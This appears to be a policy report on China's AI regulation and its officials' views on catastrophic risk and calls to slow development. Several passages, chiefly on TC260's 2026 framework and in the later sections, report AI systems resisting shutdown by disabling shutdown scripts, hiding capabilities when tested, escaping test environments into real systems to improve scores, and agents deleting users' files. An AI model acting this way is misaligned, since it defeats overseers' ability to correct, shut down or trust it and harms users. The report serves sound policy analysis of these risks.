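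### Whether China is racing towards AGI

In June 2025 the American research organisation RAND published *Full Stack*, a study of Chinese support for AI, from chips to applications. Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025) expected state support to speed up Chinese AI despite some waste, and thought China would probably remain at least a close second to the United States. In April 2026 Chan, the study's lead author, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and do not have AGI as their goal (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan 2026).

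Government policy since his testimony mostly supports this view. *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系* (Yicai, 2026) reported on 3 November that the NDRC would give priority to AI for mining, work at heights and disaster response, jobs that are dangerous, dirty or tiring. Later that month or at the start of December, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued opinions on new productive forces, which stress AI+. The Party leadership now formally backs the initiative alongside the government, and the initiative still focuses on applying AI.

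Other developments fit Chan's view less well. Graylin reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that its valuation depends on expected state support. The company is working on models that handle images and sound as well as text, because it considers them necessary for AGI. The state therefore has a stake in a laboratory whose founder is devoted to building AGI, whether or not policymakers share that goal.

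In July 2026, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, including unreleased ones. This is some evidence that officials saw frontier models as more than tools for factories. The heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to stop publishing their models, so the government may not have decided, or may have been considering narrower limits.

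The laboratories' aims differ from the government's. High Capacity's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) observes that Chinese technology leaders and researchers talk openly about AGI, while policymakers do not seem focused on a race to it. Graylin found that the laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Although this goal sounds more modest than American talk of superintelligence, human work includes AI research, so a model that met the definition could help design its own successor. A laboratory could therefore start a process of self-improvement that its staff struggled to follow, even if it never set out to build a superhuman machine.

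Graylin also found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. Several people told him that laboratories short of computing power were more likely to cut corners. They had a motive to tell an American this, since they want access to American chips, but their account is consistent with Drexel and Kelley's claim that countries trying to catch up take more risks.

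Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more encouraged. He describes the Shanghai AI Laboratory as having some of China's best methods for testing models and agents throughout their development. But the laboratory builds frontier models itself, and Triolo saw little public evidence that it has legal authority to examine other companies' models before release.

Chan's statement about AGI refers to policymakers, but laboratories can race one another even if policymakers don't encourage them. Preventing such a race would require limits on what companies may train or use internally, and the State Council included none in Document No. 11.

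## What Chinese rules require of AI developers

The State Council's AI+ document directs officials to spread the use of AI, but most of the duties of companies that build AI come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). These duties begin before a chatbot is released to the public.

### From test questions to a filing number

According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a Chinese start-up that has trained a model and wants to offer a chatbot to the public must file its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial CAC.

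Before the second filing, the company must assess the chatbot's security or pay an outside firm to do so. A national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 sets the technical requirements. The company must filter its training data and write at least 2,000 test questions covering every language and type of output that the chatbot offers. It must also update the questions at least once a month, as the China Media Project notes.

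Under the first version of the requirements, from February 2024, at least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, and could refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones. Without that last limit, a company could have passed by training its chatbot to refuse anything that sounded political.

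An answer is unacceptable if it falls under one of the standard's 31 risks. Eight come under the heading "core socialist values", which covers subversion and separatism but also violence and pornography. Most of the others concern discrimination, unlawful business practices, and individual rights such as privacy. The last two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

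If officials are satisfied, the CAC adds the chatbot to a public list, and the company must display the model's name and filing number in the app or on its product page. Companies that build an app on someone else's filed model only have to register the app with the local CAC office.

Since 1 September 2025 the start-up has also had to label what its chatbot produces. It must put a visible or audible label on content that could mislead people. It must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata, identifying the content as AI-generated and naming the provider. Social media platforms must look for the hidden label and tell their users what they find.

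After launch, the company must remove forbidden output and correct the model. If it handles the personal data of more than 10 million people, it must also audit its compliance with data protection law at least every two years. Officials can suspend the service for breaches of the 2023 rules, and several other laws allow fines.

The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that Zhipu, one of China's leading AI companies, warned in a corporate disclosure that regulators might not always find it compliant, which could bring "significant legal, financial and operational consequences". The warning suggests that Zhipu considered its duty to comply real enough to mention, but it does not show that a penalty was likely, because companies list even unlikely risks in such documents.

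### Services filed, delayed and withdrawn

The number of filed services has grown every year. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the figures for 2025, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the latest total.

| Period | Newly filed services | Total at end of period |
|---|---|---|
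| 2023 | 64 | 64 |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 1,245 |

Another 955 apps and functions that run on filed models had completed the simpler registration by the end of October 2026.

Filing has clearly not stopped the industry from growing, but these figures don't show how strict the checks are. The CAC lists the services that pass but doesn't publish how many apply, so it could be approving almost all applicants or rejecting most of them.

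The known delays and withdrawals mostly involve information control or missing paperwork. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, more than five months after showing it to invited users and two weeks after the generative AI rules took effect. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that by February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, and that Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store shortly before the rules took effect that August. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, the CAC took action against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents.

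Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes more generally of Beijing's "willingness to slow model releases". That would be important evidence of caution if the releases were slowed because of dangerous capabilities. However, there is no publicly known case of regulators blocking a Chinese model because it could help make weapons or had resisted human control.

### The rules on AI companions

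Regulators have also burdened companies for reasons that are not mainly political. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) described a draft regulation on "anthropomorphic AI", meaning chatbots that imitate a human personality. They expected it to impose significant new compliance burdens on makers of companions and chatbots. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* presents the rules as a contest between the government and the largest technology companies. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the government later banned AI partners for minors.

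The CAC extended its filing system to a new kind of product within months. By the end of October 2026, its list of newly filed services included one in the "anthropomorphic interaction" category.

The companion rules are meant mainly to protect users, and they restrict a use of AI that the State Council had promoted in its AI+ document. They are better evidence of caution than any rule about Taiwan or Tiananmen, because the Party's security was not the main concern. But officials can observe the harms at issue, dependence and distress, in ordinary users and correct the rules as they go.

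### The safety governance frameworks

The fullest official descriptions of catastrophic risk are in non-binding documents. TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024.

TC260 wrote in the first version that it could not rule out that a future AI would acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In the second version, TC260 added that such an AI might emerge after a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

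The second version also warned that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). TC260 advised developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of their training data. To guard against loss of control, it suggested circuit breakers and a "one-click" way to take over in extreme situations. It also recommended grading each system by its intelligence, its use and the scale of that use.

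On 10 September 2026, a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* said that China's AI regulator was flagging the risks of loss of control and of AI in biology. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first task" (第一要务), the phrase that the Central Committee used about development in 2005. In the same sentence, it makes preventing AI risks the starting point and the goal, and calls for research into common rules on catastrophic risk.

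They then describe behaviour the industry has already reported. Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, in some cases by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being tested and hid what they could do. At least one broke out of its test environment and entered real outside systems to improve its score. TC260 also notes that AI has begun to improve itself, and warns that it might advance faster than people can foresee and control.

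Quoting only the phrase "first task" from this document would badly misrepresent its position on risk. Like the State Council's AI+ document, it includes a clause on room for error, but it ties that clause to "sandboxes", supervised trials in which the risks stay controllable. It also calls for prompt action against any risk to human survival.

The new framework still covers anquan in the broad sense. TC260 lists foreign export controls on chips as a risk to the AI supply chain, alongside software flaws and stolen models, so a longer list of risks is not necessarily evidence of more concern about losing control of AI.

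Companies have some reason to follow the advice. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is not compulsory, but regulators can use it as a benchmark when supervising companies. Parts of earlier frameworks have also become binding. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out, and the standards on labelling were in force by September 2025.

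The rules on extreme risks have developed more slowly. According to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, TC260's May 2024 draft of the generative AI standard did not specify long-term risks. The committee described those risks at length in its first framework a few months later, so its experts knew about them. The final standard still concentrates on the content chatbots produce.

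An official at China's internet regulator has admitted that testing has gaps. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needed regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safety guardrails. The admission is credible because officials rarely volunteer such gaps on state television. It means that after three years of filing and more than 1,000 approved services, the government still lacked routine tests of the features meant to keep a model safe.

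### Agents and emergencies

The guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026 come closer to dealing with loss of control in practice. They name "operational loss of control" as a risk, and users are to keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. According to The Straits Times, developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking an agent's improper behaviour, and at recovering from it.

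Here the phrase mostly means an agent that exceeds its instructions, such as the copies of OpenClaw that deleted their users' files. Still, a company's ability to reliably interrupt an agent would also be useful against a more dangerous one.

TC260 published guidelines for AI emergencies in September 2025 that define grades of severity and set out a response to each. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks.

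### Voluntary commitments

In the December 2024 safety pledge, the 17 Chinese signatories proposed a system for testing models during development. Scott Singer saw the pledge as a sign of a "surprising consensus" between leading Chinese and foreign developers on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risk. The China Media Project replied that companies in China cannot define safety for themselves because the CAC decides which models they may launch.

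The companies' record since then has been mixed. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was absent from a second round of commitments. Some Chinese companies had also joined the commitments made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, where developers promised to publish the level of risk at which they would withhold a model. None of the Chinese signatories had kept that promise, though companies elsewhere had also complied unevenly. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory did better, working with Concordia AI to publish a process for managing frontier risks and the results of its own tests.

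Signs of change appeared in the autumn of 2026, when Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department, GLM-5.3 had been released in stages, and Moonshot had curbed Kimi's help with cyberattacks. A staged release delays income, so it is more persuasive than a signed pledge. But a company that makes such a choice voluntarily can reverse it when a competitor gets ahead.

### Which rules cover which dangers

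The table compares the main instruments. The columns for content and political security overlap, because the CAC uses the same checks for both.

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Harmful content | Political security | Accidents in use | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules and filing (2023) | Yes, for public services | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Technical requirements (November 2025) | In practice, because companies need them to file | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
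| Labelling rules (September 2025) | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | No | No |
| AI companion rules (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly dependence | No |
| AI clause of the Cybersecurity Law (January 2026) | It is law, but adds no duties for developers | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Ethics review (December 2023) | Yes, for certain research | Partly | Partly | Yes | Possibly, for highly autonomous systems |
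| Safety governance frameworks (2024, 2025, 2026) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Companies' safety commitments | No | Partly | Disputed | Partly | Partly |

Only non-binding documents clearly cover loss of control over AI, though the binding rules on ethics review may also do so. The generative AI rules and the filing system also exempt research and internal use.

The Cybersecurity Law has the highest legal rank in the table but adds the least to what AI developers must do. Legislators amended it to include a clause supporting both AI development and safety, which Concordia AI describes as mainly a policy signal. The same amendments raised the maximum fine for serious breaches of network security to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which matters more to companies than the AI clause.

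### The postponed AI law

A general AI law could close these gaps. The State Council put one on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it off the plan for 2025. Legislators have since been adding AI provisions to existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC has kept its influence through TC260's annual frameworks.

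The government has recently shown more interest in legislation. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into a broader law. On 3 November, the NDRC said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported. The NDRC coordinates AI+, so its statement suggests that support for more regulation extends beyond the CAC.

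"Whole life cycle" is the important phrase in the NDRC's statement because standards that applied from the start of training would cover the stage that the 2023 rules exempt. But the 15th Five-Year Plan already included a promise of risk management throughout a product's life, and the statement was not a draft law. Whether the standards reduce the risk of losing control of AI depends on whether they are compulsory and what they test.

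The delay in passing the law is weak evidence of risk tolerance. A government might postpone it to avoid slowing its companies down, or because it expects the technology to change before the text is finished. Passing a law would not prove much either, since it could include a great deal of support for industry, as the scholars' draft of March 2024 does.

### Leniency, censorship and frontier risks

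Zhang argued in 2024 that China's approach was strategically lenient and could lead to AI accidents "and even disasters". She recognised that the assessment before launch amounts to a licence, which at the time no other country required for such services. But she did not expect the government to be strict for long. The government makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so tough rules would hurt its interests. American chip controls gave it another reason to regulate lightly. Job losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy had not yet become a serious threat to social stability, so officials were under little pressure to act.

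Since she wrote, the rules on labels and companions have made the system stricter. But her point about conflicting interests is stronger now that the state owns part of DeepSeek.

The China Media Project objects more to the purpose of the rules than to their leniency, arguing that "AI safety" in China largely means political control. To test this, it asked three Chinese chatbots in English to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and instead described the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's model suggested some but also praised the government's programmes. One set of sample questions, marketed as a supplement to the CAC's standard, tests whether a model identifies advocating human rights as something that can threaten state power.

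This is a small test, but the answers are what one would expect from the rules. The China Media Project adds that some experts list a government's use of AI to shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk. If they are right, stricter filing requirements increase that risk and are not evidence of caution.

The argument is less convincing as an account of everything Chinese regulators do, because it does not explain the companion rules, and most of the 31 risks in the technical requirements are familiar to regulators elsewhere. The China Media Project also made this argument before TC260 published its second and third frameworks. Those frameworks show that a body under the CAC can put censorship first and still describe loss of control in detail.

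Sheehan and Singer are more hopeful about the system's future. They accept that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice". But they think China is likely to turn its frameworks into binding standards quickly. The CAC already examines models before release and can withhold a filing number. In principle, it could add questions about making pathogens to the test bank and reject any model that answers them.

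Some of the necessary work has begun. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260 has a new working group on AI safety, and that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February 2026. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported another state-led benchmark, whose stated concerns included data leaks and hallucinations. However, a poor benchmark result can stop a release only if regulators make a good result a condition of filing.

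To detect loss-of-control risks, the filing system would also need to test what a model does when it has tools and a goal, because a bank of questions only checks what a model says. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, behaviour that a list of 2,000 questions would not have revealed. Filing is also a poor way to control models that anyone can download, since users can remove the safeguards and run the models outside China. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks.

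### What strict censorship shows

The Chinese government makes companies test, label, delay and sometimes withdraw their AI products, which shows that it is not careless about every danger from AI.

The same rules are very little evidence of China's tolerance for catastrophic risk, because the Party would censor chatbots whether or not it was willing to risk losing control of AI. Censorship does show that the state can impose burdensome duties on its AI companies when it wants to. That makes the lack of binding tests for frontier risks harder to blame on weak institutions.

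The gap is some evidence of risk tolerance, since a cautious government would be more likely to have filled it. But officials may have thought the danger remote, which would reflect how they perceived the risk rather than how much risk they would tolerate. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term.

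Before September 2026, it was easier to believe that officials had not recognised the danger. TC260 has now told Chinese regulators, in a document prepared under the CAC's guidance, that models have already refused to shut down and broken into real systems. If the government's life-cycle standards do not require a test for such behaviour, that explanation will be much harder to defend.

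## What Chinese officials say about losing control of AI, and why they reject slowing down

China's leaders began warning about AI more than two years before TC260 described models that refused to shut down. Their warnings help show whether they see the danger at all, which we can't learn from slogans about development. The table lists the main statements by date.

| Date | Speaker or author | Standing | Danger named |
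|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Central Committee, at its Third Plenum | Agreed line for Party and state | None, but asks for supervision of AI safety |
| January 2025 | Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, at Davos | One of the top leaders, addressing foreigners | Reckless competition between countries |
| April 2025 | Xi Jinping, to the Politburo | The Party's leader, addressing the Party | "Unprecedented" risks, not specified |
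| July 2025 | Premier Li Qiang, in Shanghai | Head of government, addressing an international conference | None, but asks for a global framework |
| July 2026 | Xi, in Shanghai | The Party's leader, addressing an international conference | AI outside human control |
| 13 September 2026 | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | Signed essay by a minister | Six risks, beginning with political security |
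| 14 and 15 September 2026 | Guo Jiakun, Foreign Ministry spokesman | The ministry's line for foreigners | "Threat narratives", then loss of control |
| 16 November 2026 | Qing Yuan, in *Qiushi* | Signed essay in the Party's theory journal | A threat to human survival |

Sources with less authority are mostly more specific about the danger. In 2024 and 2025 the Central Committee and Xi did not say which danger they meant, and the only author here who mentions human survival is an essayist. Vague wording in a Central Committee decision does not indicate indifference, because many people have to agree on the text, but readers must guess the danger from context.

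### What the leaders said

In the Third Plenum's decision, the Central Committee asked for a system to supervise the anquan (safety or security) of AI. The clause comes in a passage on public safety, near mentions of biological hazards and natural disasters. MIRI quotes an article in The Economist that took it as Xi's clearest signal so far that he shared the concerns of AI "doomers". That probably reads too much into the clause, because the first half of the same sentence is about cybersecurity, and the drafters may have had hackers in mind. Still, the whole leadership had made AI safety a task for the state.

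Ding Xuexiang spoke at Davos on 21 January 2025, the day after DeepSeek released R1. He warned that if "reckless competition among countries" continued, the world would face a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He proposed rules made under the United Nations but did not offer to slow any Chinese laboratory. His remark could be a warning about AI, but a listener could just as easily take it as a complaint about American chip controls.

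Xi's April 2025 remarks had the most visible effect on policy. The 15th Five-Year Plan took monitoring, early warning and emergency response from them, and the same tools appeared in *Qiushi* in November 2026. Li Qiang asked for a global framework with "broad consensus" in July 2025, and Guo used the same words fourteen months later.

Xi went further at the World AI Conference in July 2026. The Straits Times reports that he asked for close attention to both "intrinsic" risks, which come from the technology itself, and "derivative" ones, and said AI should "always remain under human control". Guo and Qing Yuan have since repeated the two kinds of risk, and Qing Yuan also repeated the line about human control. Xi's own remarks are better evidence than these repetitions because nobody required him to add them.

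The idea was not new in Chinese diplomacy. In July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that countries had to stop AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse", and that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. Three years later, Xinhua used the same image to explain Xi's speech, saying that without reins, the thousand-li horse might become a wild one that humans can't control.

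### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris, a group of Chinese experts launched CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association. They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Its Chinese name, which means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", puts development before safety.

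For *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews to find out what the institute, CnAISDA, does. They found few signs that it would test models, as the British and American institutes do. Three of its members had already run their own tests, including some on whether a model could help users make dangerous chemicals. Another member, an industrial development centre under the industry ministry, has little to do with AI. The researchers suggest that it may be there to represent development interests.

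Several of the association's leaders take the worst dangers seriously, including Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who advises the State Council. Yao warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks.

The government has therefore given a platform to some of the most worried people in the country. But Singer and colleagues attribute its support mainly to a wish to take part in international discussions, and a risk-tolerant government could easily support an association that imposes no duties on companies. Singer and colleagues also suggest that Xi's April 2025 remarks may show the group's influence. If they are right, this is more important, because it would mean that experts who fear a catastrophe can reach the man who sets the direction of policy.

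### Zeng Yi and Xue Lan on slowing down

China Daily's disclaimer on its February 2026 interview with Zeng Yi makes him look more marginal than he is. People's Daily first published the interview on 9 January, in a series in which its own commentators question experts. In China Daily's English excerpts, Zeng says it is better to "slow down a bit" and lay a solid foundation for safety than to lead society into an irreversible situation. He expects the current method of training models, in which people rate their answers, to fail with superintelligence. He also says that countries with advanced AI, which plainly include China though he doesn't name it, have a greater duty to prevent reckless development.

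Zeng has warned about AI since at least 2023, when he told the UN Security Council that it could cause human extinction and signed the open letter for a six-month pause that Zhou Hongyi rejected. Editors at the Party's main newspaper would have known this when they chose him.

Xue Lan was more guarded. At the end of July 2026 he gave People's Daily an interview, which the newsletter Pekingnology translated. He divided AI's risks into misuse, loss of control and effects on society, and called loss of control "the most concerning one". He then said, unprompted, that more and more people in the industry were asking whether to press the pause button.

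When his interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue didn't say yes or no. He described AI that keeps improving itself without human engineers, so that nobody could know how capable it might become, and agreed that this would take people out of the loop. "That is a stage that must be avoided," he said. His answer implies limiting one kind of research, which a country could do without slowing everything else.

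Xue also explained Chinese optimism about AI by saying that Europeans and Americans lived through the painful early years of past industrial technologies, which were mature by the time they reached China. He acknowledged that a fear of missing the next technological revolution "certainly" exists too. Drexel and Kelley blame censorship for the same optimism.

### The calls to slow down in September 2026

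On 8 September 2026 the American news site Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Two days later Guangming Online carried a Global Times report on what it called a "doomsday warning" (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). Chinese censors evidently saw no need to stop the public from reading that AI might cause human extinction.

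Dario Amodei published an essay on 12 September asking AI companies to advance their models' capabilities more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. But Amodei also wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". The Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) describes curbs on China as part of his wider case for a global slowdown.

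At the Foreign Ministry's briefing on Monday, a Reuters reporter asked about calls for a slowdown and the supposed Chinese threat in a single question. Guo Jiakun replied that spreading "threat narratives" (威胁叙事), along with confrontation and vicious competition, would only disrupt global AI governance. Xinhua's Chinese report gives the full question, but its English story, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), omits the part about China as a threat and presents Guo's reply as a response only to the calls for a slowdown.

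In the English version, Guo seems to be mocking the fear of AI. The Chinese wording fits a complaint about portraying China as a threat at least as well, and the ministry often makes that complaint. But Xinhua, a state agency, chose the word "fear-mongering" itself, so it can't have minded giving the impression that Guo was mocking the fear of AI.

On Tuesday a Bloomberg reporter asked Guo to explain further and to say how China assessed the risk that AI could help people make biological weapons. Guo responded by repeating Xinhua's sentence about preventing loss of control. In the text that Sina reprinted, he also pointed to TC260's new framework, published the day before, and said that a few countries or companies can hardly find a workable solution alone. He did not mention biological weapons or say whether laboratories should slow down.

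Neither answer contains an argument against a slower pace. The Global Times, which had earlier reported the danger, was blunter and attacked Anthropic's proposal as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

### Chen Yixin's essay

The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published his essay the day after Amodei's. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that he named six main risks. He listed political security first. His remedies were Party leadership, monitoring and domestic technology. According to The Straits Times, he worried most about deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare", followed by cyberattacks.

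The Swiss journalist Pejakovic (2026), in *Jetzt hat sogar China Angst vor KI*, concludes that American technology bosses fear for humanity while Party officials in Beijing fear for their power. That summarizes Chen's essay fairly, but Xue Lan's interview shows that it is a poor summary of Chinese opinion. Chen runs the agency that catches spies, and a head of counter-espionage in any country would probably put hostile influence and hacking near the top of a list of AI risks.

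Chen also named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. For him, dangerous AI is a capability the United States already has. On that view, China has a reason to build its own models faster, because a pause would leave it exposed to the American ones.

His remedies would do less against other dangers. Domestic technology can protect Chinese networks from American access, but a Chinese model could also get out of control. Monitoring might help with both problems, depending on whether officials watched how people used AI or how the AI itself behaved.

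### The *Qiushi* essay

The strongest Chinese statement about catastrophe came two months later, on 16 November, when *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), signed by Qing Yuan. The journal gives no affiliation, and the name may be a pen name, since Party journals often print them.

Most of the essay concerns familiar subjects such as deepfakes, military AI and the gap between rich and poor countries. At the end of a long paragraph on cross-border risks, Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that AI might develop goals that people did not intend during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), when it becomes more capable very quickly, and that major risks to human survival might even emerge.

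On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website ran a shorter version that kept these words almost unchanged, so they were not an editor's oversight. Human survival had come up on an official website before, and the new element in November was the journal's standing. The Straits Times reports that the CAC had earlier posted an expert's commentary on TC260's second framework, and that the commentary explained the principle of "preventing loss of control" as a guard against risks to human survival and development.

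Qing Yuan's remedies are much milder than the diagnosis. They include shared tools for detecting risks, monitoring throughout AI development, "red lines" and reasonable room for industry to experiment. Qing Yuan also says AI must always remain under human control. Because rival blocs cannot agree on everything, Qing Yuan would start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

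Qing Yuan doesn't call for slowing down in the essay, but wants governance to catch up with the technology so that innovation and risk control advance together. Qing Yuan also complains that talks on one technical standard can take years while AI changes daily, and that the United Nations struggles to coordinate the many separate efforts. If both complaints are right, governance will not catch up soon unless the technology slows down, and Qing Yuan doesn't address this.

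If Xi or the Central Committee had written the essay, it would be better evidence that the government sees a threat to human survival and accepts it. Still, the essay shows that editors at the Party's theory journal thought the threat suitable for print, which makes it harder to believe that no senior official has heard of it.

### Would a cautious government also refuse?

Chinese officials and commentators give several reasons for rejecting a slowdown. A reason is weak evidence of risk tolerance if a government that feared AI but was behind in developing it would give the same reason.

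Thorbecke writes that Beijing sees the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Amodei's essay gave Beijing grounds for this view, because he asked for chip restrictions at the same time. Even a cautious government would very likely have rejected that combination. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a cautious government would have refused with probability 0.85 and a risk-tolerant one with probability 0.95, the refusal raises the probability that Beijing is risk-tolerant from 50% to only about 53%.

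At least one Chinese AI researcher sincerely shares this suspicion. Irene Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu expects AI to match his own specialised programming within six months or a year. He keeps working on it because he thinks other companies would end his career in the same way if he stopped. From outside, this looks like tolerance of a harm he foresees, but he feels he has no choice.

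**The American lead.** Trump has refused to slow down because America is ahead, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), and a freeze would preserve that lead. Before the two presidents met in September, Rapley's *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (2026) imagined Xi telling Trump that anyone worried about his own AI should do something about it. That reply had some justification, because in July OpenAI agents had escaped and broken into the systems of Hugging Face. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, used a Chinese model to investigate. But the problem was no longer only American, because a month later the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around its own test restrictions.

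A cautious government that was behind in AI could reasonably refuse to stop first. It could still promise to stop at a certain level of capability if the leader stopped there too. Such a promise would not constrain China until it reached that level, yet no Chinese official seems to have made one in public. Beijing might have avoided it because it did not want foreign inspectors in its laboratories or did not want to admit to being behind. If a cautious government had a 35% chance of making the promise and a risk-tolerant one had a 10% chance, the absence of a promise would raise the probability that Beijing is risk-tolerant from 50% to 58%, a larger increase than its refusal to stop first would justify.

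One part of Anthropic's programme, placing independent monitors inside AI companies, would not have preserved anyone's lead. The Straits Times notes that China has proposed nothing similar, although its standards let developers hire outside assessors. Being behind is a weak excuse for this, since China could put Chinese monitors into Chinese laboratories without American help. Worries about secrecy or cost might explain the omission, but so might a belief that the danger is remote.

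**The right to develop.** Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87 percent of large models, 86 percent of AI start-ups and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital, and argues that developing countries must not suffer a new "historical injustice". A cautious government might well say the same. The argument supports giving poor countries access to AI, but a pause in training more capable models would not take existing ones away from them. Xue Lan thinks that perhaps only China and the United States can build frontier models. If so, a limit on building them would barely affect most of the countries on whose behalf officials make the argument.

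The same concern can lead to the opposite conclusion. In October the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 interviewed Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of an AI safety organisation, at a forum near Beijing (*米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, 2026). He said that at a meeting he attended before the forum, delegates from developing countries had voiced strong anxiety about AI, and that many countries feared a new technological dependence. He argued that the race must slow down to give the world time to share the benefits. He added that aviation and the drug industry would never accept the 20 percent chance of catastrophe that some leading AI scientists estimate. The website of China Youth Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Youth League, republished the interview, so the case for slowing down can appear in official media, at least when a foreigner makes it.

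Guo's answer of 15 September implies a further reason for rejecting a slowdown, which is that any solution must come through the United Nations. China has more support there than in a small group led by Washington, so it would prefer the UN however much it feared AI. But it didn't wait for the UN in November 2024, when Xi agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Both sides probably gave up little, since neither is likely to have wanted such a system, but the agreement treated them equally and didn't preserve an American advantage. This suggests that Beijing will accept limits on those terms.

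### Three readings of the record

MIRI's April 2026 memo presents these statements as evidence that China has been willing to engage on AI governance since at least 2017. MIRI wrote the memo for readers who doubt that China would ever cooperate, and it makes a good case against that view. However, most of the officials it quotes were addressing foreigners, and they offered talks and frameworks. None of them offered to limit how capable Chinese models become, which a slowdown would require.

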